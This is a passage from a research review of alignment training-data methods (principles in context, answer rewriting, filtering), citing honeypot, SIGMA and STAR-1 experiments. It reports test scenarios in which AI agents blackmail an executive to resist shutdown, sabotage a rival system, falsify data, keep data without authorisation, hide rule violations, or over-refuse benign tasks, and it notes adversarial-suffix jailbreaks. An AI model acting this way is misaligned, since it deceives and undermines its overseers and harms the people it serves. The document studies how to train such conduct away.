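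*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* later applied deliberative alignment to agents. It used SFT and RL on synthetic tasks with conflicting rules to train o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions such as lying, falsifying work and hiding rule violations. Covert behaviour fell sharply on tests unlike the training tasks but did not disappear. Part of the fall probably came from the models' situational awareness, and later capability training removed some of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues tested their students straight after alignment training, so later capability training could weaken SIGMA's results too.

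### The honeypot instruction experiment

Anthropic tested the effect of context more directly with its synthetic honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude respond to them with no added instruction, then used a judge model to keep only the transcripts in which it did not misbehave, about 10,000 in all (30 million tokens). In every one, Claude made the right decision in a situation much like the tests, yet training on them lowered Claude Sonnet 4's misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

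The team then added a short instruction to the system prompt while Claude wrote its answers, removed the instruction before training, and applied the same kind of filter. The best instruction produced the drop to about 3% mentioned earlier, and a drop to about 1% with more data. Both sets of answers reach the right decision, so the difference between 15% and 3% comes from something other than the decision.

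The instructions were two or three sentences long, and none mentioned blackmail, sabotage or any other feature of the tests:

| Instruction | What it told the model |
|---|---|
| Deference | Give people the relevant information and let them make important decisions |
| Transparency | Be open about reasoning and limitations |
| Norms | Keep to established rules and guidelines |
| Honesty | Be truthful and oppose all forms of deception |
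| Uncertainty | Admit doubt about the right course of action |
| Handling injustice | Object openly to unjust rules and argue for changing them |
| Conglomerate | A blend of the six above, with the final decision left to humans |
| Ruthless | Stop at nothing to achieve its goals |

The conglomerate instruction worked best. Kutasov and colleagues used the ruthless instruction differently, placing it in the training prompt before well-behaved answers, and report that this lowered misalignment further. The result fits context distillation, since an instruction to be ruthless makes a good answer less likely and so gives the student more to learn from it. Leaving good principles in the training prompt gives the student less to learn, because they make the good answer likely already.

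Two published excerpts show what the conglomerate instruction changed. In one, written under that instruction, an assistant responsible for security could alter performance data to protect its position. The metric is unfair to it, and its colleagues agree. It reasons that it opposes deception, that changing the data would falsify records, and that a compliance email has warned against unauthorised changes. It plans to finish its urgent work, document the situation, argue openly that the criteria are flawed and look for proper channels.

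In the other excerpt, written without an added instruction, an assistant assesses damage to fishing vessels. Staff emails suggest that it sabotage a rival system, whose quick assessments have missed dangerous faults. The assistant considers the urgent repair, the rival's record, and the accidents that may follow if the rival takes over. It refuses in a single sentence, saying that sabotage would compromise its integrity and could create unpredictable risks.

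Both assistants refuse, but a student trained on the second excerpt spends most of its tokens explaining why its goals matter, which is close to the reasoning that leads models to misbehave in the tests. SFT trains the student to reproduce all of this reasoning. In the first excerpt, the assistant calls itself "explicitly opposed to deception", repeating the deleted instruction almost word for word. The content of a principle can therefore reach the student after developers have removed the principle. The excerpts come from different scenarios, so the scenarios rather than the instruction may explain some of the contrast.

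### Five versions of one spec

The honeypot experiment compared short instructions about character. Zhang and colleagues instead varied the version of a full model spec that Qwen had in context while it generated its training answers. Their main spec has chapters on safety, ethics and helpfulness, divided into eight principles with explanations of the values behind them. They compared it with four alternatives.

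- A rules-based spec, which has detailed subrules in place of the explanations of values, performed about as well.
- A spec with only the titles of the principles reduced misalignment by less.
- A safety-only spec reduced misalignment the most, but the student's score on AgentHarm's benign tasks fell to 66.8, from 76.6 before training.
- A helpfulness-only spec did not reduce harm on AgentHarm or the pursuit of power on InstrumentalEval, and it did less than the other specs on Agentic Misalignment.

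The helpfulness-only spec works rather like a placebo, since the teacher still had principles to read and apply, but they were mostly about something else. Its poor results make it unlikely that any respectable document would have produced the gain by making the teacher more careful. Similarly, if the principles only reminded Qwen of values it already understood, a list of their titles should have worked nearly as well as the full text.

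The safety-only result shows a drawback of this method, which is that the student learns whatever the principles make the teacher do, including its excesses. A teacher given only safety principles has no stated reason to finish a harmless task that looks slightly risky, and the student learns the same hesitation. A developer who tracked only the misalignment rate would have chosen this spec and ended up with a less useful agent.

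The similar results for values and rules are harder to interpret. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) argues that rules written like a legal code, as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment, can make a model too strict or brittle. It proposes that models also reason from example cases, and reports that this improved safety and reduced refusals of harmless requests. SIGMA's rules-based spec included principles on helpfulness, which may have prevented this problem. Researchers have also compared values and rules in midtraining on documents, where the student reads about the principles directly.

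Another group questions whether developers should remove the rules. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) trains a model to retrieve safety rules when it judges that it needs them. As a control, the researchers rewrote the training data so that the model no longer looked anything up, changing lines such as "I should retrieve the relevant safety policies" to "According to my safety guidelines". Training on the rewritten data gave a worse overall balance between safety and other abilities, and the researchers infer that keeping rules separate from reasoning harms the reasoning less.

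This is consistent with the mathematics result from Lu and colleagues, because their model lost its templates at test time, whereas this one could still look up its rules. Removing the principles from the training data is essential only if they will be absent when the model is used. The control is also not a full test of context distillation, because the researchers adapted reasoning written around retrieval instead of having a teacher write new reasoning with the rules in its context.

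### What else the instruction changes

The main objection to crediting the principles is that an added instruction changes many features of an answer at once. An assistant told to think carefully, admit uncertainty and explain itself will probably write longer, calmer answers that show more of its reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of their comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results, which rules out the number of examples as the explanation, but not their length or style.

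A better control would be an instruction that asks for equally long and careful reasoning without mentioning any values. If training on those answers also brought the misalignment rate close to 3%, the principles would explain little of the gain. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from examples of admirable reasons for good behaviour than from examples of good behaviour alone. On that interpretation, putting principles in context is one way to get a teacher model to write down good reasons, and another stage could do the same.

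The judge's filter may also have made the comparison less even. It removes transcripts in which the teacher gives in to the temptation. A teacher without guidance is more likely to give in when the scenario is most tempting, so the 15% dataset may have lost more of those scenarios. The instruction would then have improved the mix of scenarios as well as the answers. Training only on scenarios that passed the filter under both conditions would settle this.

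Claude, a teacher that already behaves well, also wrote the difficult-advice drafts with part of the constitution in context. Training on those drafts without the final rewrite only lowered the misalignment rate from 22% to 19%. If principles in context were sufficient by themselves, the drafts should have lowered it much more.

Context distillation may explain this. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes misbehaves in honeypots, and even when it refuses it may reason little about the choice, so an instruction can change its answers a lot. A model is likely to give a worried engineer sensible advice even without the constitution, so adding the constitution improves the answer less. Qwen started with a misalignment rate of 79.1%, so it had a lot of room to improve by reading the spec. If this is right, the method will help less as models get better, unless developers find prompts that the teacher still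 handles badly without guidance.

The advice dataset was also about a tenth of the size of the honeypot dataset and much less like the tests, either of which could explain the weaker result. The size of the change that the principles make is measurable without training anything. For each answer written with the principles in view, an experimenter can compute

$$\log p_T(y \mid S, x) - \log p_T(y \mid x),$$

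the difference between the answer's log probability with the principles and without them. Averaged over a dataset, this estimates the KL divergence that the student has to close when it starts as a copy of the teacher. A much smaller average per token for the advice drafts than for the honeypot answers would support the explanation that the teacher had little to gain from the constitution. If the averages were similar, the principles changed the advice drafts just as much, and the weak result must have another cause.

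## The view that rewriting the answer carries the gain

Training on the difficult-advice drafts barely changed Claude Sonnet 4's misalignment rate, but training on Claude's rewrites of them reduced it almost to zero. This is the main evidence that revision is what makes a training answer good, and that the earlier stages mostly supply a draft to revise.

The idea is plausible because writing and reviewing are different tasks. A model writes an answer one token at a time, and each token limits what can follow. A model that reviews a finished draft can read all of it and may detect contradictions, such as a third paragraph that recommends the kind of shortcut the first warned against.

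### Anthropic's step-removal experiment

The table gives the average misalignment rate on the three honeypots for each version of the dataset that Kutasov and colleagues tested.

| Training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22% |
| Difficult advice without the answer rewrite | 19% |
| Difficult advice without the prompt review | 2% |
| Full difficult-advice pipeline | About 1% (implied) |

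The paper attributes "a 19x reduction in misalignment rate" to the rewrite. It never states the full pipeline's rate as a number, but a nineteenfold drop from 19% implies 1%. The introduction describes the rate as zero, which would make the ratio meaningless.

Small measurement errors can greatly change a ratio of small numbers. The 2% for the version without the prompt review is within the error bars, so the full pipeline's true rate could also be 2%, which would make the reduction 9.5-fold. If the true rate were 0.5%, the reduction would be 38-fold. Percentage points are a more stable measure, since the rewrite accounts for about 85% of the total drop from 22% under any of these values.

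Kutasov and colleagues don't give the size of the error bars, the number of test runs, or the number of students they trained on each dataset. A few dozen runs per model are enough to distinguish 19% from 1%, so the main result would hold even with fairly small samples. Distinguishing 22% from 19% would take about 1,400 runs per model, so the unrevised drafts may have had no effect. Researchers can't measure the variation between training runs by adding test runs, and if the team trained only one student on each version, some of the gap could be luck.

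Removing the rewrite takes away both a second attempt at the answer and a second reading of the constitution. The team published only one conversation in full, about the power grid, and did not include its draft, so readers can't see what the rewrite changed.

The team does show how the student's reasoning changed. In the blackmail test, models that choose to blackmail often reason that using the executive's affair is an "ethical gray area" but the stakes are high. After training on difficult advice, the student lists five options, including blackmail, raising concerns with management and accepting the shutdown. It rejects blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and concludes that the company's decision is legitimate and that it has no right to resist by unethical means. A matching excerpt from the student trained on unrevised drafts would show whether the rewrite caused this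 change.

Kutasov and colleagues also expect the rewriting step to become less important, since a newer model could draft and rewrite an answer at once. *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) adapts the pipeline for Claude Opus 5 in roughly this way. Opus drafts a conversation, a fresh instance rewrites the prompt to make it more realistic, and Opus then answers the new prompt from scratch with the relevant section of the constitution in view. Opus also scores the results and the researchers filter them, but no step revises an answer.

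Lowet and Kurzeja used this data, along with stories about well-behaved AI characters, to train small add-ons for Qwen3.5-4B. In an agentic test that gave the model a chance to leak embarrassing information, the add-ons almost eliminated leaking. A strong teacher can therefore produce effective data without revising its answers. But their dataset had about 45 million tokens, fifteen times as many as Anthropic's, and they did not test whether rewriting the answers would have improved it.

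### Google DeepMind's advice

Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team reached a similar view of rewriting through practice. It trained Gemini 3 Flash to show a set of positive traits, using a pipeline closely modelled on Anthropic's. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher, and a short list of traits replaced the constitution. In the rewriting step, the teacher had to make each answer fit the trait more closely without making it sound like a performance. Unlike Anthropic's six-step pipeline, this one ended with a filter that discarded unrealistic or poor answers and removed prompts that were too similar to others.

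The team found it useful to show the teacher an unguided answer to the prompt it was reviewing. If that answer is full of platitudes, the prompt probably needs details that force the model to engage with the situation.

Fine-tuning on the resulting conversations improved Gemini 3 Flash on all four of the team's safety tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. The training data were single exchanges in which the model gives advice. In the tests, the model faced a client with escalating delusions, pressure to break constraints to meet a target, the Agentic Misalignment scenarios, and an auditor that adapted its approach over five turns.

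The team recommends that developers on a budget save the most expensive model for the critique and rewrite, because that stage "seems to be the most important one to get right". It also says that critiquing a bad answer can produce a better result than a single attempt by the same model, as long as the model can rewrite the whole answer. The team's tentative explanation is that critique is easier than generation, and that a model can't identify which of its choices will turn out badly until it reads them.

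The team publishes no figures to support this recommendation. Its tips for midtraining on documents include critiquing drafts aggressively and ideally rewriting them from scratch, but it says it generally ran no comprehensive ablations. The tips are the main differences between the datasets that worked and those that did not. These datasets differed in several ways at once, since the better ones also had more structured scenarios and stricter realism checks.

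Other developers of synthetic documents also rewrite routinely. In Anthropic's document pipeline, a new instance of Claude lists the problems in a draft and then writes an improved version. The prompt states that most drafts need only minor edits and that Claude may copy a good one unchanged. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) often found a rewrite necessary, and had the same model revise each draft against an eight-point rubric. Experienced teams clearly think rewriting improves the text, but only an ablation can show how much a student model gains from it.

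### Whether the critique helps

Google DeepMind treats critique and rewriting as a single stage in its advice, but a model can rewrite a draft without first describing its faults. Bai and colleagues compared revisions written with and without a critique in models of several sizes, scoring them with a preference model trained to recognise harmlessness. Small models wrote less harmful revisions after a critique, but the critique made no noticeable difference for large models.

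When Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, they found that many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. The model therefore didn't need an accurate critique to write a better answer, perhaps because a capable model can revise well with little more than an instruction to remove harmful content. They kept the critiques anyway, because critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it find subtler harms.

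The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. Later revisions raised the harmlessness score further but lowered the helpfulness score. Bai and colleagues warn that preference models become less reliable at high scores. Giving the model more principles to draw on did not significantly affect harmlessness.

A small model may fail at the critique step. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first suppressed each model's tendency to refuse by removing one direction from its internal activity, a technique called abliteration. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, critiqued its answers and rewrote them.

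The two models built on Llama improved the most, and one of them, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, eliminated harmful content in several categories. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 improved much less. They often failed to identify harmful answers, and some of their critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. The ordinary Llama model often identified the harm but then added a warning instead of removing the harmful content.

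Chacón Menke and Phan suggest that architecture matters, but their method may have caused much of the difference. Abliteration hardly changed the Llama models' scores on other tests, while Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance. Qwen could still classify harmful situations in multiple-choice questions. The experiment also had no direct revisions for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the critiques helped, hurt or made no difference.

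### Revising answers at use

The two critique studies rate the revised answers a user would see, but do not test students trained on those answers. Most recent work on revision does the same. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether revision improves an answer that a model has already written with the principles in view, as in difficult advice.

In Reflect, a method from Bell and colleagues, the model reads a whole constitution, drafts an answer and rates the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating is below 3, the model writes a critique and then a new answer. Bell and colleagues chose principles that developers had not trained the models to follow, such as including a historical parallel from a non-Western context. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 judged that answers violated a principle, averaged over all the principles, for two sets of 500 prompts.

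| Model | SafeRLHF prompts, draft (%) | SafeRLHF prompts, after Reflect (%) | HH-RLHF prompts, draft (%) | HH-RLHF prompts, after Reflect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7.7 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 6.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0 | 2.9 | 13.8 | 7.7 |

Revision reduced violations in every case, so it still helped when the principles were already in context. The gain was largest where the drafts were worst. Bell and colleagues think the judge probably favours answers that mention each principle explicitly, which may have exaggerated the gain. In a check with 50 people, however, the judge agreed with human raters about violations 81% to 89% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

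Revision helped much less when the drafts were already good. With a constitution of ordinary principles such as honesty and helpfulness, GPT-4.1-mini's drafts had a violation rate of only 0.27%, and Reflect lowered it to 0.20%. Another critique-and-revision method, adapted from earlier work, raised it to 0.60% after one cycle, though on the unusual principles the same method did better than Reflect, with a violation rate of 1.8%. The differences on ordinary principles are fractions of a percentage point and could be noise, but the increase fits Bell and colleagues' warning that unnecessary revision can damage a good answer.

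Anthropic's result looks surprising given these figures. Claude's difficult-advice drafts were presumably sensible already, so Reflect suggests that revising them would help only slightly, yet training on the rewrites greatly improved the student. Either the drafts had faults that matter for training, such as thin explanations, or small improvements add up when a student learns from thousands of revised answers.

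In a follow-up, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out the process without being prompted through it. A trained model still receives a constitution with each request. In a single response, it drafts an answer, assesses it and decides whether to keep or revise it. If it decides to revise, it adds a critique and a new answer.

In the SFT phase of training, the model learns from examples that combine its own drafts with assessments, critiques and revisions by GPT-4.1. Two-thirds of the examples end in a revision. In the RL phase, a judge model rewards drafts that beat those of the untrained model and revisions that beat the model's own drafts, with a bonus for doing both. Each example includes a random selection of principles, so that the model learns to apply whatever constitution it is given.

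Bell and colleagues tested five models on principles that had not appeared in training. In 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, a judge preferred the trained models' answers to those of the untrained models with the same principles in the system prompt. Against untrained models prompted to critique and revise, the trained models won 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons.

These models were supposed to learn when to revise, but they revised on more than 90% of the test prompts, while the prompted versions ranged from 21% to 99%. The reward encourages this, because a model that keeps its draft earns nothing for revision and loses the bonus. Many of the prompts were also chosen to clash with the principles, so frequent revision may have been appropriate. To separate the quality of revisions from their frequency, Bell and colleagues looked at prompts where both versions revised.

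| Model | Win rate over prompted revision, all prompts (%) | Win rate where both revised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 66.8 | 55.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.5 | 58.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.2 | 64.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.0 | 76.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 86.9 | 82.9 |

For both Olmo models, the interval around the second figure includes 50%, so the trained models may not have written better revisions. Most of the larger Olmo model's advantage came from prompts where at least one version kept its draft. This suggests that rewriting can improve even a draft the model would have kept. Anthropic's pipeline, which rewrites every answer, is based on a similar assumption.

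Length is another possible explanation. The trained models' final answers were about twice as long as those of the prompted versions. Win rates changed little when Bell and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, but that check covered only prompts where both versions revised their answers. People preferred the trained models' answers in 85.3% of comparisons, compared with 91.3% for the judge.

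Bell and colleagues compared the Reflect-Reasoning model, which revises its answers when responding to a user, with a model trained on revisions beforehand. The second model was Olmo 3 7B, trained with their own version of Constitutional AI, which does not teach a model to revise as it answers. With the principles in both models' prompts, the judge preferred the Reflect-Reasoning model in 77.1% of comparisons on general principles, 72.4% in medicine and 59.0% in finance. However, the tests used new principles, and only one of the two models had practised applying a changing constitution.

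### Training students on revised answers

An experiment can show that rewriting produces an alignment gain only if it trains one student model on revised answers and another on the drafts. Anthropic's experiment does this directly. Bai and colleagues come close, because the helpful-only model that wrote their drafts is a reasonable stand-in for a student trained on those drafts. They took about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harm, generated four successive revisions for each, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions along with ordinary helpful answers. In conversations with crowdworkers, this student was less harmful than the helpful-only model, but also less helpful. Revision clearly improved the training data in this case, but many of the drafts contained harmful content for it to remove.

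Bell and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 answers to real user requests that Reflect had revised, then tested it with no constitution in its prompt. Its average rating against the principles rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5, close to what the full Reflect process achieved. However, they did not train a model on the unrevised drafts for comparison. With the principles in its prompt, GPT-4.1-mini's drafts on the SafeRLHF prompts already averaged 4.55, so training on drafts of that quality might have worked almost as well.

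The team also tried DPO, a preference-based method that trains a model to favour the revised answer over the draft. This raised the rating only to 1.70. Both answers in each pair were written with the constitution in view, so the model learns only what revision added, which was probably very little. But Bell and colleagues used a learning rate multiplier of 0.1 for DPO and 2 for SFT, and that alone could explain the small gain.

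They also report that using the fine-tuned models inside Reflect could give worse results than using an ordinary model. They suggest that the fine-tuned models had learned to imitate the structure of a good answer and mention principles by name, which made faults harder to detect during self-evaluation. Training on polished answers may therefore teach a student model how a good answer looks more thoroughly than the judgement behind it.

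The most carefully controlled evidence comes from *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026). Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. Training on narrow harmful examples like these can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Epifano selected a quarter of the bad medical answers at random. In one version of the dataset he deleted them, and in another he had Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite replace each one with a correct answer to the same question. He trained three models on each version for the same number of steps.

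With the original data, 28.5% of the students' coherent answers to a set of open questions were misaligned. Correcting the selected examples lowered the rate to 19.5%, while deleting them lowered it only to 26.8%. With half of the bad answers selected, the rates were 14.1% after correction and 26.3% after deletion. Correction also worked better than deletion with a different base model and with bad financial advice.

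Two controls suggest that the gain comes from the content of the new answers. In a smaller experiment on a tenth of the bad answers, a model reworded them but kept the bad advice, and the misalignment rate was 29.6%, no better than with the original data. Correcting the same examples lowered the rate to 24.8%. Using the correct answers that came with the original dataset gave a similar rate of 25.1%. Passing text through another model therefore seems to bring no benefit unless the advice improves, though with three students per version, the experiment could have missed small effects.

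Correct answers also helped when they were not rewrites of the bad ones. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad examples and added correct answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1%, so these answers achieved part of the effect. He also trained already misaligned students for another 107 steps. Corrections of the original bad answers reduced the rate to 2.4%, correct answers to other medical questions reduced it to 2.5%, and an equal amount of ordinary chat reduced it only to 14.9%.

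Anthropic asked its rewriter to bring each answer closer to the constitution, so it also matters whether instructions about values improve a rewrite. Epifano tested this with answers to everyday questions about topics such as bicycles and home improvement. A rewriter told to be careful and honest and to avoid harm produced no measurable advantage over one with neutral instructions. But these questions rarely pose an ethical dilemma, so the safety instruction had little to change. The experiment would test Anthropic's claim more closely if it used difficult-advice prompts and drafts that were already reasonable.

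## The view that filtering carries the gain

The case for filtering is that a capable teacher model already writes excellent answers some of the time, so developers only need a reliable way to find them. Epifano's results count against this view, since deleting half of the bad medical answers hardly reduced misalignment. But his student models still trained on the other half, and deletion is only one kind of filtering.

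### What a filter can change

Filtering can mean three things. Rejection removes every example that falls below a standard. Best-of-N selection samples N answers to the same prompt from the teacher and keeps the highest-scoring one. Deduplication removes examples that closely resemble others, regardless of quality. Rejection and best-of-N selection mainly change the answers a student is trained on, while deduplication mainly changes the mix of prompts.

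SIGMA combines rejection with best-of-N selection. In one version of its ecology prompt, the project lead approves a one-time analysis of old data but does not authorise the assistant to keep the data. In a hypothetical case, the teacher writes four answers and the rubric has five criteria.

| Answer | What the assistant proposes | Satisfies the spec? | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Run the analysis and quietly keep the data | No | 3 of 5 |
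| B | Run the analysis without keeping the data, with few details | Yes | 3 of 5 |
| C | Run the analysis without keeping the data, with full details | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| D | Ask again for approval that the lead has already given | Yes | 1 of 5 |

The rule rejects A for breaking the spec and then picks C, which meets the most criteria of the remaining answers. Suppose the one criterion C misses is that the assistant should disclose its own interest in keeping the data. If none of the four answers discloses that interest, no selection rule can put the disclosure into the training data, but a rewriter could add it to C in one sentence.

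More samples help only if the teacher sometimes gets it right. If each answer is good with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ answers is good is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

If each answer the teacher writes has an independent probability $p$ of being good, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is good is 97% when $p$ is 0.2, 15% when $p$ is 0.01, and zero when the teacher never writes a good answer.

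Selection also can't move the training answers very far from the teacher's usual ones. The KL divergence between the two is $-\log a$ for a filter that passes a fraction $a$ of the teacher's answers. For best-of-N selection without ties, it is

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

or about 1.8 for 16 answers. That is the total for a whole answer, however long. Rewriting an answer or adding principles to the teacher's context has no such limit, because either can change every sentence. A small shift can still be valuable if it affects the one decision that matters, such as whether to blackmail someone.

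### SIGMA's best of 16

The strongest case for filtering comes from SIGMA's SFT pipeline, which reduced Qwen's average rate on Agentic Misalignment from 79.1% to 3.8%. Qwen wrote 16 answers to each of 14,274 prompts, about 228,000 in all, and at most one answer per prompt went into training. Zhang and colleagues write the choice as

$$j^* = \underset{j \,:\, R_{\text{spec}}(x,\, y_j) = 1}{\arg\max} \; R_{\text{rubric}}(x, y_j),$$

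where $R_{\text{spec}}$ equals 1 only if the answer fully satisfies the spec, and $R_{\text{rubric}}$ is the share of the task's criteria that it meets. They break ties at random.

The SIGMA paper reports no ablation of answer selection, so the step's contribution is unknown. The closest comparison is the paper's version of deliberative alignment, which used one answer per prompt with no selection and reached 11.6%. Almost all of the gap between the two students comes from the blackmail scenario, where the rates were 30.0% without selection and 9.0% with SIGMA's full pipeline. Both students had rates below 3% for leaking and murder. SIGMA's student also scored higher on AgentHarm's benign tasks (76.7 against 71.8), though the confidence intervals overlap.

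Those students trained on different prompts, so selection might explain all of the 7.8-point gap or none of it. Even if it explained the whole gap, it would account for only about a tenth of SIGMA's total improvement. A direct test would train another student on one of the 16 answers, chosen at random. Qwen has already generated the answers, so this would need only one more training run.

The spec filter, which is half of the selection rule, may do very little, since every answer in the pilot for the deliberative alignment baseline passed it. A filter that passes everything has $a = 1$, so its KL divergence is zero and the student trains on the teacher's unfiltered output. The rubric probably rejected more answers on SIGMA's own prompts, since the pipeline accepted a pair of tasks only if Qwen failed at least one criterion when answering without the spec.

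### The two scores as rewards

Zhang and colleagues did test the two scores separately in RL, where the scores serve as rewards. The rubric score is again the share of criteria met, and the spec score is the share of the spec's eight sections that the answer satisfies. SIGMA multiplies them, so an answer needs to do well on both. The table shows the results on the same prompts, and lower numbers are better in every column.

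| Reward | AgentHarm harm score | Agentic Misalignment, average (%) | InstrumentalEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6 | 79.1 | 56.6 |
| Spec only | 26.7 | 16.0 | 43.4 |
| Rubric only | 16.1 | Described as ineffective | 34.2 |
| Spec multiplied by rubric | 14.9 | 9.0 | 28.9 |

The spec score accounted for most of the improvement on Agentic Misalignment but did not reduce compliance with harmful orders on AgentHarm. The rubric score had the opposite pattern. Some of the smaller differences could be noise, including the gap between 34.2% and 28.9% on InstrumentalEval, where each figure has an interval of about ±8 points.

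GRPO learns only from score differences between answers to the same prompt, so a broad score may provide little training signal when most answers get the same mark. A rubric written for one task can distinguish between answers that a general document would score the same. But it may also reward details unrelated to ethics, which could be why rubrics alone had so little effect on Agentic Misalignment.

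These results show that the choice of scorer can greatly change what a student learns from the same prompts, but they are weaker evidence about filtering finished answers. RL is a kind of repeated selection, in which the student writes eight answers to a prompt, training favours the better ones, and the updated student writes the next set. Over SIGMA's 446 training steps, the student can therefore reach answers that it almost never wrote at the start, which a filter applied once to a fixed set of answers can't make it do.

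### High and medium scores in STAR-1

The most relevant experiment on safety data is in *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which uses deduplication and rejection to produce a dataset of just 1,000 examples.

1. The team collected 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates and near-duplicates, which left 40,961.
2. GPT-4o sorted the instructions into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm.
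3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answered each instruction with the safety policy for its category in view.
4. GPT-4o scored each response for safety, use of the relevant policy rules, and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 responses, about 6%, earned full marks on all three.
5. The team removed examples from overrepresented sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

This pipeline rejects some examples and then balances the rest, with one answer per instruction and no best-of-N selection. A test of the scoring filter compared students trained on 1,000 high-scoring examples with students trained on 1,000 medium-scoring ones. The table gives the average share of safe responses across four tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks. It also includes SafeChain, an earlier safety reasoning dataset that doesn't cite explicit policies.

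| Training data | 1.5B student (%) | 7B student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.8 | 45.4 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 random examples | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 examples | 71.3 | 70.6 |
| STAR-1, medium scores | 76.0 | 83.9 |
| STAR-1, high scores | 90.3 | 93.3 |
| STAR-1, high scores, reasoning removed | 54.1 | 79.2 |

With the number of examples held constant, the high-scoring examples raised safety by 14.3 points more than the medium-scoring ones in the smaller student and 9.4 points more in the larger. But the medium-scoring examples alone produced about three-quarters of the improvement in the smaller student and four-fifths in the larger, so most of the gain didn't depend on a high score.

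Removing the reasoning from the high-scoring examples hurt performance more than switching to medium-scoring examples did, particularly for the smaller student. But the students are reasoning models, so training them on answers alone also removes a format they normally use.

Wang and colleagues compared high-scoring responses with medium-scoring ones, not with unfiltered data. A random 1,000 of the 40,961 responses would include only about 58 with full marks, but also bad responses that a medium-scoring set might exclude. The high and medium sets also contain different instructions. DeepSeek-R1 probably earned full marks more often on clear cases, so the filter may have improved the mix of instructions as well as the answers. Choosing between several responses to the same instruction would avoid this problem.

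The scoring criteria also resemble the tests, which measure whether a model responds safely to harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues tried STAR-1 on less similar tests, after adding examples meant to limit unnecessary refusals and training Qwen 3.6-27B on the resulting 1,900 examples. The average rate on Agentic Misalignment fell from 79.1% to 27.2%, a large drop for so little data about a different kind of problem. But the score on AgentHarm's benign tasks fell from 76.6 to 65.3, and the rate on InstrumentalEval hardly changed.

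Wang and colleagues also found unnecessary refusals in their own tests, so they added harmless instructions that resembled the harmful ones. This raised the share of borderline but safe requests that two student models answered from 68.9% to 78.1%, but lowered average safety from 94.0% to 90.3%. A stricter filter could not have supplied these examples, because the original instructions were all harmful.

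Deduplication removed 92% of the original instructions before DeepSeek-R1 answered any of them. This saved a lot of computing, but the high-versus-medium comparison does not test how deduplication affects safety.

### Filters that read and filters that measure

Training on ordinary instruction data can weaken a model's existing safety, even when the examples appear harmless. In a more controlled experiment on this problem, *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) removed 20% of Tulu 3, a public dataset of 939,343 examples. It compared several ways of choosing which examples to remove, with random removal as a control, and trained each student three times.

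One filter used a language model to rate how safe each example looked, then removed the fifth rated least safe. Another used each example's gradient, which is the direction in which training on it would push the model's parameters. This filter calculated gradients for the Tulu 3 examples and for 43,469 known unsafe responses, then removed the fifth of Tulu 3 that pushed a model most strongly in the unsafe direction.

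The table shows how often an attack made each student comply with a harmful request. The attack adds a string of characters chosen to make compliance more likely.

| Student | Full dataset (%) | Judge filter (%) | Gradient filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

The judge filter barely helped, while the gradient filter beat every alternative, including random removal. The judge could assess only an example's content, and the damaging examples did not look dangerous. Among the maths problems, the gradient filter more often removed solutions with Python errors or with arithmetic written as a story. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and don't claim they cause the harm.

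This is good evidence that filtering can work and that a plausible judge can choose the wrong examples. But the gradient filter limited the damage from general training data and did not teach new behaviour. Qwen still complied in 37% of attacks. Similarly, in *DataShield* (2026), removing the riskiest 20% of examples from two other instruction datasets made attacks succeed less often, but some students remained much less safe than before fine-tuning.

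Reddy and colleagues suggest also using their method to screen synthetic data. That would be a useful test for alignment pipelines, where most answers already look good. A gradient filter might find good-looking answers that teach the student model very little, or even make its behavior worse.

### Better labels and better students

Researchers sometimes measure a filter by how well it agrees with people. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, did this with pairs of transcripts from customer-service agents. They instructed an agent to perform well, acceptably or badly on a criterion such as friendliness, then labelled the transcript where the agent was told to perform better as the winner. Agents don't always follow these instructions, so some labels were wrong. Two judge models compared the transcripts, and the filter dropped any pair where either judge disagreed with the label.

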